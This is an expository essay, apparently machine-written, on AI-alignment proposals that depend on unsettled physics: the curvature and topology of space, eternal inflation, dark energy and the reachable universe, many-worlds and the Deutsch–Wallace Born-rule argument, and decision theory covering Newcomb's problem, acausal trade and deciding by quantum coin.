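# Alignment strategies whose viability depends on unresolved questions in physics

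## The open questions in physics and the decision theory behind the proposals

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. Most work on it consists of training methods, tests and safeguards that would work equally well in any universe with the same computers. But a small group of proposals work only if the universe has some unconfirmed feature, such as branching quantum worlds or a vast number of civilisations beyond the range of any telescope.

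A hypothetical laboratory has two designs for an advanced AI. Exactly one is safe, and the evidence is evenly split between them. The staff let a quantum measurement decide, building one design if a photon hits the left detector and the other if it hits the right. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Both designs then get built, and some branches are certain to contain the safe one. Whether that guarantee is worth having depends on how one weights the branches. If only one result ever occurs, the laboratory has the same 50% chance of safety that it would have had by picking a design itself.

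### Three ways to depend on physics

Plans can depend on an unproven assumption in three ways, which call for different treatment.

With payoff dependence, a plan has a benefit only if the assumption is true. For example, a bargain with a distant civilisation is worthless if there is no such civilisation. Suppose a plan gives up 1 unit of value and returns 50 if the assumption holds. The plan is worth doing for anyone whose credence in the assumption (the probability they assign to it, given what they know) is above 1 in 50, so doubt about the physics alone is not reason enough to reject it.

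With ranking dependence, every option does some good whether or not the assumption is true, but the best option depends on whether it is. If plan A yields 10 units when the assumption is true and 4 when it is false, and plan B yields 6 in both cases, plan A has the higher expected value only when credence in the assumption is above one third.

With method dependence, the assumption breaks the calculation. If the total value of the world is already infinite, no finite gain or loss changes it. Assigning a low credence to this possibility does not help, because any nonzero fraction of infinity is still infinite.

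### The visible universe and the rest

Light has had about 13.8 billion years to reach Earth. Space has expanded in the meantime, so the furthest matter whose light has reached us is now much more than 13.8 billion light-years away. *Special theory of regularity* (2022) gives the radius of the observable universe as about 46 billion light-years. Earth is at the centre of this sphere only because we are observing from here, and observers in another galaxy have their own sphere. According to *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, the whole universe is much bigger than the observable part unless we live in a "small universe", one that closes on itself within the range of our telescopes.

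*Special theory of regularity* also holds that claims about anything outside the observable universe have no scientific standing, because no data come from there. *Concluding Perspective* replies with a series of small steps. Nobody doubts that there are galaxies too faint for present telescopes. Other galaxies are invisible because their light hasn't reached us yet. In an accelerating universe, there are also galaxies whose light will never reach us, although they came out of the same big bang. It is hard to say at which step the galaxies become less real. This is a good argument that there is more of the same a little beyond the edge. It is a much weaker argument for infinite space or for separate universes with other laws, since those need a theory to support them.

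### Curvature, topology and infinite space

The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in flat space, more in positively curved ("closed") space, and less in negatively curved ("open") space. Cosmologists express the curvature of the universe as a number, Ω<sub>K</sub>, which is zero for flat space. Confusingly, Ω<sub>K</sub> has the opposite sign to the curvature, so a positive Ω<sub>K</sub> means open space.

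*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) gives the usual argument from the universe's curvature to its infinite size. If the universe is flat or open, homogeneous (the same everywhere on average) and simply connected (any closed loop can shrink to a point), then it is infinite and contains infinitely many civilisations.

Measurements bear on the first of those conditions. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps the distances of tens of millions of galaxies. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, combined its data with the cosmic microwave background, the light left over from when the universe became transparent. They found Ω<sub>K</sub> = 0.0021 ± 0.0011, about two standard deviations (2σ) from flat, in the direction of an open universe. Chance alone produces a deviation of at least 2σ about once in 22 tries and one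 of at least 3σ about once in 370. Physicists usually require 5σ before announcing a discovery. *It's All Ok* (2025) converts an earlier form of the same hint into a radius of curvature of about 21 Hubble lengths, or about 300 billion light-years.

The hint is fragile. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) reports it at 2.4σ, but finds that it drops below 2σ with a different statistical treatment of the microwave background and disappears if dark energy is allowed to change over time. The sign of the curvature has also varied between datasets. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) reports that recent data lean mildly towards open space, whereas the Planck satellite's 2018 data alone pointed to closed space.

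Even a perfect measurement showing that space is flat or open would not show that it is infinite. In *The Topology of the Universe*, Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026) call the belief that it would a long-standing misconception. Curvature is a local property, and spaces with the same curvature can differ in topology, the way they connect as a whole. The simplest example is a room where anyone who leaves through one wall comes back in through the opposite wall, and the floor and ceiling are joined in the same way. The angles of every triangle in it add up to 180 degrees, so it is flat, but its volume is finite. Flat space has 18 possible topologies, and open and closed space have infinitely many each. Einstein's equations are also local, so they give little or no help in choosing among them. Only clear positive curvature would settle whether space is finite, because closed space is finite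 in every topology, provided the curvature stays the same beyond the horizon.

Bostrom's third condition, simple connectedness, is therefore the weak one. Given current ideas in quantum gravity, Copi and colleagues think it very plausible that the universe did not start out simply connected.

If the way around the universe is short enough, the microwave background contains pairs of circles, in different parts of the sky, with the same pattern of hot and cold spots. Astronomers have searched for these circles and found none. According to Copi and colleagues, the shortest trip around the universe that starts and ends at Earth must exceed 98.5% of the diameter of the shell from which the background light came, or roughly 90 billion light-years. For a few topologies, the Planck team found a limit slightly above the full diameter. But these limits apply to loops through our position. In some flat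 spaces, loops elsewhere could be six times shorter, and in one special case shorter still.

Many proposals need only a large world, one with many civilisations that we can never reach or observe, rather than an infinite one. We can estimate a rough minimum for the size of space from the curvature data. Suppose the true value of Ω<sub>K</sub> lies three standard deviations below the estimate of Adame and colleagues, at −0.0012. Space is then closed, with a radius of curvature of about 415 billion light-years, and in its simplest form it holds some 3,400 times the volume of the observable universe. Whether that makes a large world depends on how often civilisations evolve. If they arise once per million volumes the size of the observable universe, we are probably alone. Bostrom himself thinks it far from certain that the observable universe contains anyone else.

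### What eternal inflation adds

Inflation is a hypothetical burst of extremely fast expansion in the first instant of cosmic history. In many models it ends at random, at different times in different places. In the time lengths take to grow by a factor of 2.7, volumes grow about 20-fold. If inflation stops in half of a region during that time, the half still inflating ends up with about ten times the region's original volume. The inflating part therefore never runs out, and it keeps producing bubbles of ordinary space, each of which is in effect a universe. This process is called eternal inflation.

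If eternal inflation is true, there is a large world whatever the shape of our own space. Bostrom lists it among the grounds for expecting other civilisations, along with string theory, which seems to allow a vast number of different kinds of universe. But eternal inflation is an extrapolation from models of inflation, and direct evidence is hard to get. *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016) states that no observation can test for another bubble universe unless it has collided with ours. The curvature of space gives a small indirect clue. Copi and colleagues note that there is a known way for an open universe to emerge from an earlier period of inflation, but none for a closed one, so firm evidence that space is closed would count against our living in such a bubble.

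### Dark energy and the reachable universe

In 1998 two teams of astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Physicists attribute this to dark energy, which makes up about 68% of the contents of the universe. The standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, treats the density of dark energy as constant. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) rejects a 2025 claim by a team at Yonsei University that the expansion is not accelerating at all. The current dispute is about whether dark energy is weakening.

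For long-term plans the answer matters because acceleration sets a limit to travel. *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) gives the definition of this limit, the future event horizon. With the speed of light c written in, it is

R = c · a(t) · ∫ dt′/a(t′), taken from now to the infinite future,

where a is the scale factor, the relative size of the universe at each time. The integral adds up how far light can still get while space stretches under it. With the values that Adame and colleagues obtained on the standard model (matter at 30.4% of the total, a Hubble constant of 68.1), R comes to about 16 billion light-years. A probe that leaves today at almost the speed of light can reach only galaxies that are now within that distance, which is between 4% and 5% of the volume of the observable universe. We see the other galaxies as they were long ago and can never get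 to them.

The limit of the reachable universe shrinks by about one light-year per year, measured in coordinates that expand with space. A thousand-year delay therefore reduces the reachable volume by about one part in five million. On the standard cosmological model, settling more galaxies is a very weak reason to hurry AI development.

If dark energy weakens enough for the expansion to slow down permanently, the integral grows without limit, there is no event horizon, and any galaxy is reachable given enough time. *Numerical coincidences and 'tuning' in cosmology* notes that in a decelerating universe our remote descendants would see galaxies that lie beyond our horizon today. If the energy density of empty space ends up negative, the expansion eventually stops and reverses. The reachable region then depends on how much time is left before the collapse.

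The evidence that dark energy is weakening looked strongest in 2025. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) reports that DESI's galaxies, the microwave background and supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey together gave a 4.2σ preference for changing dark energy, which fell to 3.2–3.4σ after astronomers updated the supernova data. In August 2026 Adame and colleagues added new measurements of distant hydrogen clouds and got 2.7σ without supernovae and 3.0–3.5σ with them, depending on the supernova catalogue. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which adds South Pole Telescope data, reports less than 3σ with two of three supernova catalogues.

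Cosmologists disagree sharply about the DESI result. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by it, and the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou as confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. Efstathiou gives his reasons in *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations* (2026). With DESI and supernova data alone, the preference for changing dark energy is 1.6σ for the largest new catalogue and 2.0σ for a smaller one. The second figure drops to 0.25σ when he removes the nearest supernovae. Different telescopes observed those supernovae, and a brightness mismatch of about 1% between near and far ones is enough to look like new physics. He adds that errors in the microwave background data could do the same.

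His objection is strong against the supernova evidence but weaker against the preference that remains when supernovae are excluded, because there he has to rely on possible errors that nobody has demonstrated. Constant dark energy is still the safer assumption, but a plan for the far future should not treat it as settled.

Predicting a collapse requires a further step. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) fits the data with a simple model in which a field rolls down from a maximum of its potential energy. It reports a 93.8% probability that the minimum is below zero, which would eventually make the universe collapse. That probability assumes one model and one set of priors, and in the single best fit the minimum is not below zero. The field also has to start extremely close to the maximum, for no known reason, and the probability does not specify when a collapse would happen.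 The difficulty is general, because the event horizon depends on the entire infinite future and every measurement is of the past.

### Interpretations of quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics describes an object by a wavefunction, which gives each possible result of a measurement an amplitude. The square of the amplitude is the probability of that result. Between measurements, the wavefunction changes smoothly according to Schrödinger's equation and contains many possibilities at once. Yet a measurement shows only one result. The measurement problem is the puzzle of how this happens, and the interpretations of quantum mechanics are rival answers to it.

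To mark the centenary of quantum mechanics in 2025, *Nature* carried out the largest survey yet of physicists' views on the theory. *Scientific American* also published Elizabeth Gibney's *Nature* report on the survey, under the title *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*.

| Interpretation | What happens in a measurement | Share naming it as favourite |
|---|---|---|
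| Copenhagen | The object takes on a definite property only when someone measures it | 36% |
| Epistemic | The observer's information changes; the wavefunction was never a physical thing | 17% |
| Many-worlds | Every result occurs, each in its own branch | 15% |
| Pilot wave (Bohm and de Broglie) | It reveals a property that the particle already had, with a wave guiding its path | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | The wavefunction collapses by itself, almost at once for large objects | 4% |
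| Relational | A result holds relative to one system, and there is no state of the object alone | 4% |

The survey's design limits what we can conclude from these shares. Nature contacted 15,582 physicists, mostly people whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and 1,101 (7%) replied. Those interested in the subject were presumably more likely to answer. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, told Gizmodo that some categories were misleading and invited contradictory answers (*Survey of 1,000 Experts Shows Quantum Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything*). Most importantly, only 24% of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct. Most of the others see theirs as an adequate placeholder or a useful tool, according to CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025).

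The 15% is the share of respondents who like many-worlds best, not the probability that branches exist. The survey supports the claims that many-worlds is a respectable minority view and that specialists have not converged. Among respondents who had done research on the foundations or philosophy of quantum mechanics, only 20% chose Copenhagen.

### Which questions an observation could settle

The question of dark energy is the most tractable of these. Further DESI data and better calibration of nearby supernovae should show whether its density has changed so far, but not what it will do in a hundred billion years.

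No observation could show that space is infinite, because a large enough finite space looks exactly the same from inside. But one confirmed set of matching circles would show that space closes on itself in at least one direction, and firm positive curvature would be strong evidence that it is finite. The planned LiteBIRD satellite might, in principle, extend the search to loops 1.2 times the diameter of the background shell, a small gain given that loops could be any length. Similarly, the scar of a collision would be evidence for other bubble universes, but the absence of one means little.

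The interpretations of quantum mechanics broadly predict the same results. Spontaneous-collapse theories are the clearest exception, because they alter Schrödinger's equation. Experimenters can test this by putting larger and larger objects into two states at once and checking whether the combination breaks down by itself. If it does, many-worlds in its usual form is false, but if it never does, the Copenhagen and pilot-wave views survive along with many-worlds. In a Nature survey, 58% of respondents were hopeful that experiments will help to decide between the viable approaches. Physicists have not yet agreed on a test that would confirm the other branches predicted by many-worlds.

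### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Anyone who acts before these answers arrive has to act on credences. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. For each act, multiply the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and add up:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(act, state)

The break-even credences of 1 in 50 and one third given earlier come from this rule. The rule leaves open which probability to use when the act is evidence about the state of the world.

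The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

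Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. In Newcomb's problem, the money is already in place, and your choice can't change that. If your credence that the closed box is full is q, taking it alone has an expected value of $1,000,000 × q, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so you take both.

Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news, so it uses the probability of each state given the act. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one. With these sums, taking one box is better whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

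People who take one box point out that they nearly always leave rich. People who take both answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that each one-boxer passed up $1,000. In their counterexample to one-boxers' reasoning, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking would then be evidence that you have the gene, but they argue that it would be absurd to give up the pleasure to avoid that evidence, because abstaining wouldn't change your genes. Evidential theorists reply that you already know about your desire to smoke, so the act tells you nothing more. This reply commits them to the view that a choice is evidence about anything else only to the extent that it goes beyond what the agent already knows about itself.

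### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other does. The numbers are the utilities for you and the other player.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose the two players are exact copies of each other, in identical rooms, going through the same reasoning from the same inputs. A causal decision theorist treats her copy's choice as a fixed fact and gives some probability q to the copy cooperating. Her expected payoff is 3q if she cooperates and 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1 if she defects, which is always more. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1. An evidential decision theorist notes that her copy will do whatever she does, so she cooperates, because cooperating gets her 3 and defecting gets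 her 1.

Real counterparts are rarely exact copies. If the other player matches your choice with probability r, cooperating has an expected value of 3r and defecting has an expected value of r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r. An evidential decision theorist therefore favors cooperating only when r is above 5/7, or about 71%, so a vague likeness between two agents is not enough at these stakes.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, tells an agent to follow the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it is in. An updateless agent cooperates with its copy, because one policy fixes the behaviour in both rooms, and it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It differs from evidential decision theory when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts in the million only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing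 the million. An evidential decision theorist who sees the million takes both boxes, since her choice is no longer evidence about the contents. But an agent with that policy usually finds the large box empty, and gets $11,000 on average. The policy of leaving the $1,000 whenever the million is there, and taking it otherwise, averages about $990,000.

The drawback of this policy is that it can require a sacrifice even when the agent can see that the sacrifice gains nothing. Updateless decision theory is also incomplete, because it requires the agent to work out what would follow if its own reasoning reached a different conclusion, and there is no agreed way to calculate that.

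Whether an unreachable civilisation can matter to a plan depends on the choice of decision theory. A causal decision theorist may care about what happens there, but nothing she does can affect it. Under the other two theories, the civilisation can matter despite the distance, as long as agents there reason similarly enough to the planner.

In acausal trade, two agents who cannot communicate benefit each other, each acting on a prediction of what the other does. For example, one civilisation spends resources on what another values because it predicts that the other does the same for the same reason.

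Bostrom describes this kind of coordination among advanced civilisations, in which each would model the others' choices and base its own on what it expects them to do. This requires a partner to exist, which is a question for cosmology. With the payoffs in the table, the prediction must also match the partner's choice with a probability above five in seven, even though nobody has ever observed such a partner.

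## Many worlds and deciding by quantum coin

Most decisions come out the same whether or not the world branches. Wiblin and Harris (2021) asked Wallace, a philosopher of physics and a leading defender of the many-worlds interpretation, about this in *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications*. Someone who believes in a single world and sees an even chance of outcomes A and B multiplies the value of each by one half and adds the results. Someone who believes in many worlds does the same sum, because they expect A in half of the branches and B in the other half. Wallace adds that if the world branches, it always has, so people who talked about probabilities were talking about fractions of branches without knowing it.

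Changing one's mind about physics can still change one's values. A person who drove home drunk without an accident may come to see the drive as worse, because in some branches the car hit someone. Expected utility theory permits this, since it leaves the utilities up to the agent. Wallace thinks that anyone who had thought clearly about small chances of disaster would already have been very worried about them. He compares many-worlds to the discovery that the lights in the sky are other suns, which transformed our picture of the universe but did not make it more acceptable to let a child starve.

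Branching also seems to make each act less important, since the person acting occupies an ever smaller part of the whole. Wallace responds by comparing kicking a kitten now, before the world splits into a million branches, with waiting ten minutes and kicking it in every branch. In both cases, a million branches end up with a hurt kitten.

Your counterparts in other branches will mostly choose as you do, but this correlation doesn't change how evidential decision theory ranks your options. Each counterpart's act does its own good or harm, so the correlation scales up the value of every option alike. Correlation can change the ranking when your payoff depends on what others do. Wallace considers 1,000 very similar people who can each pay $1 to press a button, with everyone getting $100 if at least 800 press. An evidential decision theorist presses, while a causal one does not. Nobody can set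 up this game between branches, because what happens in one branch can't affect the payoffs in another. The exception would be agents who act on predictions about other branches, as in the bargains described in the next section.

### The Deutsch–Wallace argument

So far, "half of the branches" has meant half of the branch weight, where a branch's weight is its squared amplitude. Under the Born rule, squared amplitudes are probabilities. This rule needs a defence on many-worlds because every result is certain to occur, so it is unclear what the probabilities are probabilities of.

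In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch proposed to derive the rule from decision theory. Wallace, in *Everettian Rationality*, argued that Deutsch's proof essentially succeeds if many-worlds is assumed, and he later put it on an axiomatic footing in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009). The conclusion is that a rational agent who knows she lives in a branching world will rank bets on quantum measurements by

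EU = Σ w<sub>i</sub> × u<sub>i</sub>

where w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of branch i and u<sub>i</sub> is the utility of what she gets there. This is the usual formula for expected utility with weights in the place of probabilities.

The simplest case is a particle with equal amplitudes for "up" and "down". One bet pays a prize on up and the other pays the same prize on down. They lead to these states:

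- Bet 1: √½ (up, prize) + √½ (down, no prize)
- Bet 2: √½ (up, no prize) + √½ (down, prize)

In every branch, the agent then destroys all records of which way the particle went. She doesn't mind, because she cares only about the prize. Both bets now end in the same state, √½ (prize) + √½ (no prize). If her preferences depend only on the final state, she must value the bets equally, so up and down count equally. The argument fails for unequal amplitudes, because swapping the prizes would then give a different final state.

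Now suppose that up has a weight of 1/3 and down has 2/3. The amplitudes are √⅓ and √⅔. In the down branch only, the agent measures a second particle, which has equal amplitudes for left and right. The down branch splits in two, each part with amplitude √⅔ × √½ = √⅓, and the state becomes

√⅓ (up) + √⅓ (down, left) + √⅓ (down, right).

The second measurement does not change anyone's prize, so the agent should be indifferent to it. She now faces three branches of equal amplitude, which count equally by the first argument, and the result is down in two of them. A bet that gives 9 units of utility on down and nothing on up is therefore worth 6.

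The same trick works for any rational weights, given enough extra measurements, but it doesn't work directly for irrational ones. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) notes the same limit in a related derivation by Sean Carroll and Charles Sebens. Wallace handles irrational weights with a continuity axiom, under which a strict preference survives a sufficiently small change in the acts.

### Why counting branches fails

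*Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) reports that critics have discredited arguments for assigning probabilities by counting branches, which it traces to the 1970s. Branch counting may seem more natural, and it would always give each result of a two-result measurement a probability of one half.

One fault of counting is that it conflicts with experiment, as Mandolesi (2015) explains in *Analysis of Wallace’s Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*. Suppose a laboratory prepares 1,000 particles, each with a weight of 90% for up. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible sequences of results, and more than 99.8% of them contain between 450 and 550 ups. If every sequence counted equally, the staff should expect about 500 ups, but real laboratories would get about 900.

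The other fault is that there is no definite number of branches to count. Branches form by decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings stops an object's possible states from interfering with each other. This happens continuously and almost everywhere, and the number of branches depends on how finely one divides the world. Wallace told Wiblin and Harris that after one experiment there might be 10 versions of him at one level of detail, and 100 or 1,000 at finer levels. A Geiger counter in a Chinese laboratory constantly splits the world without making any difference he would notice.

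Simon Saunders has revived branch counting in a form that avoids these faults. He gives equal probability to branches of equal amplitude, and the resulting probabilities are the squared amplitudes. Hugh Everett, who invented the many-worlds interpretation, had already proved that if a measure over branches stays the same when they split further, it must be the squared amplitude.

Counting would also have absurd consequences for ethics. If every branch held a full world's worth of value, measuring one particle with two equally weighted outcomes would double everything good in the universe. Making 300 such measurements would multiply it by 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, which no charity could match, yet nobody's life would be any better. A pessimist who thinks that life contains more misery than joy would have an equally strong reason to ban the measurements. Counting would also favour delaying anything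 good. If the number of branches doubled every second, a treat would be worth about 10<sup>18</sup> times as much after a one-minute wait.

If value scales with weight, none of this happens. The 300 measurements produce 2<sup>300</sup> branches, each with a weight of 1/2<sup>300</sup>, so the total is unchanged.

### Objections to the axioms

The absurdity of counting branches doesn't prove that rationality requires weighting them by squared amplitude. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008, later revised) objects that Wallace proves only that his assumptions imply the Born rule, and critics dispute those assumptions. Mandolesi checked the derivation line by line and found it mostly correct, with some repairable errors. In the second part of his study, *Analysis of Wallace’s Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics II* (2018), he examined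 the axioms and found most of them far from reasonable.

One of Mandolesi's objections is to the erasure step. The two bets must end in exactly the same quantum state, so the agent has to erase every trace of the result from her memory and surroundings. But elsewhere Wallace relies on lasting traces in the surroundings to explain why separate branches never merge. A defender could reply that nearly identical states are good enough. Mandolesi answers that a slight difference between two quantum states can contain whole worlds of tiny weight, and that no one can neglect those worlds before deriving the Born rule.

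Mandolesi also disputes the assumption that the agent is indifferent to extra branching, which the 1/3–2/3 case needs. Wallace argues that extra branching leaves her reward unchanged. This is true if "reward" means the cash, but she might also care about the branching itself. If "reward" means everything she cares about, the argument assumes its conclusion. Mandolesi grants that crude branch counting fails, but points out that subtler measures might exist, such as the average count over a sensible range of levels of detail.

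A third objection uses these bets, in which up and down have equal weight:

| Bet | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | Win $1,000 on up, pay $100 on down |
| B | Win $1,000 on up, nothing on down |
| C | Play B, and on down go on to play A |

An agent who would rather play A than do nothing must, on Wallace's axioms, prefer C to B. This makes sense with Born weights and utility proportional to money, since C is then worth $725 and B $500. But the agent doesn't have the weights yet. She knows only that B leaves some versions of her with $1,000 and some with nothing, while C leaves some with $1,000 and some $100 poorer. C is better only if the extra winning branches make the winning side larger in some sense, so according to Mandolesi the axiom already assumes that branches have a size.

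The continuity axiom has a similar problem. Suppose a device prepares an electron so that its spin will be measured as up, and a bet pays $1,000 for up and costs $1,000,000 for down. No device is perfect, so the spin will be down in some branches with a small total weight. Under the Born rule, the bet is good if that weight is below about 0.1%. Without the rule, the agent knows only that some versions of her lose a million dollars, and she has no grounds for treating them as negligible.

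The philosopher David Albert proposed a deliberately silly rival rule, which is to care about each branch in proportion to its weight multiplied by how fat you are in it, because there is more of you there. This rule conflicts with the axioms because your concern for a branch would change whenever you gained or lost body weight, so plans made today would clash with later choices. But the example shows how heavily the case for using branch weight alone depends on those axioms. Someone who doesn't already see why branch weight matters may still wonder why it is a better guide than body weight.

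Adlam and Barandes (2026) take the objection further in *Against Many Worlds*. Wallace can't give the natural reason for being rational in his sense, that it makes success more probable, because he is trying to derive probability. In some branches, people do the opposite of what is sensible and prosper.

His defenders reply that anyone who bets against the Born rule is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Adlam and Barandes answer that the loss isn't guaranteed, since in some branches the bookmaker inexplicably fails to go through with the bets. To dismiss those branches because their amplitude is tiny, one needs a threshold below which branches don't count and a reason for choosing it. *Incoherent?* (2025) describes a related objection, by Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault, that physicists can't even show that separate branches exist without first treating small amplitudes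 as unimportant.

Adlam and Barandes conclude that many-worlds can't account for the Born rule and is therefore not a viable interpretation. If they are right, any plan that depends on branches is undermined. The evidence for quantum mechanics consists largely of observed frequencies that match squared amplitudes. If branch weights don't work like probabilities, those frequencies are no evidence for many-worlds. So anyone confident enough in many-worlds to act on it should already treat weight as probability, whether or not Wallace has proved that they must.

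### Weight as a measure of care

A more modest position is to stipulate that weights guide rational choice. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (Price, 2008) quotes the philosopher David Papineau, who holds that believers in many worlds may do this and be no worse off than anyone else, since philosophers have no agreed justification for acting on probabilities in a single world either. Hilary Greaves developed a version in which a branch's weight is a "caring measure", which is how much the agent should care about what happens in that branch. The agent isn't uncertain about anything, since she knows that all the branches will exist.

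Price thinks this underestimates the difference between one world and many. In a single world, we discount unlikely victims because we are fairly confident that they will never exist. In a branching world, the victims in low-weight branches certainly exist and suffer. Greaves needs a reason to care less about them despite that certainty, and Price finds none.

In his example, a shark bites off his right leg at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to grow a mirror-image copy of his left leg and attach it, with a small risk of complications, and he is inclined to accept. Then he learns that the surgeons will make a mirror-image copy of his whole body and take its only leg, leaving the copy to wake up in another ward with no legs. He is much less happy with this, and being told that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight doesn't reassure him.

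Price concludes that choosing between quantum bets is like dividing goods among a group, where maximising a weighted sum is only one option. Suppose a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. No child is worse off under the second will, but many people would call it worse because it is unjust. Greaves replies that the cases differ because everyone in the branches is the agent herself. Price answers that decision theory is about what the chooser cares about now, and that it makes no difference whether the people affected are her future selves.

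Price's examples show that logic permits other preferences about the whole set of branches, but they don't supply a rule anyone could live by. "Never knowingly harm one branch for the benefit of others" would forbid crossing the road, since in some branch the driver dies swerving to avoid you. Wallace made the same point to Wiblin and Harris about moral theories that treat killing as infinitely bad, which already fail in a single world because every act has some tiny chance of killing someone. For everyday choices, weighting branches by squared amplitude has no workable alternative, but it is closer to a reasonable preference than to a theorem.

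### Counting only the survivors

Some people would accept the weights but leave out the branches in which they are dead. In quantum Russian roulette, a measurement either wins the player a fortune or triggers a device that kills them instantly, so every version of the player who experiences anything afterwards is rich. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* describes the argument that the subjective probability of survival is 1 because nobody can observe their own instant death. The physicist Max Tegmark takes the implications seriously, but Carroll, Papineau and Wallace see no compelling reason to treat survival differently from any other result.

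Suppose a civilisation must choose between two AI projects. The first leads to extinction in branches with 99% of the weight and to a future worth 100 in the remaining 1%. The second is safer and leads to a future worth 99 in every branch. If the civilisation averages only over branches where it survives, the first project scores 100 and the second 99, so it would choose near-certain extinction. If it averages over all branches by weight and counts extinction as zero, the first project scores 1 and the second 99.

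Suppose someone could rescue the doomed 99% and give them a good but lesser future, worth 50. The survivors' average would fall from 100 to 50.5, so by this rule the rescue is much worse than no rescue. The rule also can't evaluate an act that leaves no survivors, because there is nothing to average.

The rule rests on a confusion between what survivors will observe and what the chooser causes. Even if there is only one world, survivors of Russian roulette are certain to find themselves alive, and nobody concludes from this that the game is safe.

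### Splitting the timeline

Some people concerned with existential risk have suggested making important decisions by quantum measurement, such as whether a large funder backs an AI company, because the resulting branches may face different dangers. Choosing the colour of a house this way wouldn't help, since the same asteroid or pandemic would hit both branches. If two branches each face a 50% risk of extinction and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. If they can only survive or die out together, it is 50%. The expected fraction of branches that survive is 50% in both cases.

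Suppose a government can either speed up AI research or restrain it. One policy leads to a 98% risk of catastrophe and the other to no risk, and the evidence about which is which is evenly balanced. The government can toss an ordinary coin, meaning one that lands the same way in practically all branches. A digit of pi that nobody has looked up would also work. Or it can toss a quantum coin, so that each policy is adopted in half of the branches by weight.

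The results depend on what the 98% means. It could be a share of branches, so that the dangerous policy ends in catastrophe in 98% of the branches that adopt it, measured by weight. Or it could express ignorance, so that there is a 98% chance that the policy is fatal in every branch that adopts it and a 2% chance that it is harmless in all of them.

| Meaning of the 98% | Coin | Weight that survives | Expected | Chance that at least 40% survives | Chance that at least 40% is lost |
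|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of branches | Ordinary | 100% or 2%, equally likely | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of branches | Quantum | 51% for certain | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Ignorance | Ordinary | 100% (51% likely) or none (49% likely) | 51% | 51% | 49% |
| Ignorance | Quantum | 50% (98% likely) or 100% (2% likely) | 51% | 100% | 98% |

The quantum coin leaves expected survival at 51% and changes only the spread. With the coin, it is certain that a large share of the branches survives, and certain or nearly certain that a large share is lost.

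### Who should care about the spread

A person who accepts the Deutsch–Wallace argument should be indifferent between the quantum coin and an ordinary one. She multiplies the value of each branch by its weight and adds up the results, and with either coin the expected total is 51% of the value of a good future. The argument that justifies using branch weights in decisions therefore also removes the reason to prefer the quantum coin.

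Preferring the quantum coin requires a concave utility function over branch weight, in which each extra unit of surviving weight is worth less than the one before. Suppose the 98% is a share of branches and the value of survival is the square root of the surviving weight. The ordinary coin is then worth 0.57 on average (half of √1 plus half of √0.02), and the quantum coin is worth √0.51, or 0.71. A convex function reverses the preference. If value is the square of the surviving weight, the ordinary coin is worth 0.50 and the quantum coin 0.26.

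Concavity has some intuitive appeal. A perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* would be worth less than the original, and someone whose whole family is in danger may care especially that at least one of them lives. If humanity's existence is valuable in this way, the first few branches where it survives add the most value. But if it is especially good that humanity survives somewhere, it may also be especially bad that it dies out somewhere, and the quantum coin makes both nearly certain. Price's suggestion that we should first do no harm to our descendants in any branch also counts against the coin. Preferring the coin requires a particular view about good and bad outcomes in other worlds, which few people have considered and nobody has shown to be correct.

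Another reason to randomize does not depend on branches. If saving the world takes 500 units of progress, a 1% chance of 501 units is better than a guaranteed 409. This is a reason to take risks, and an ordinary gamble works as well as a quantum coin.

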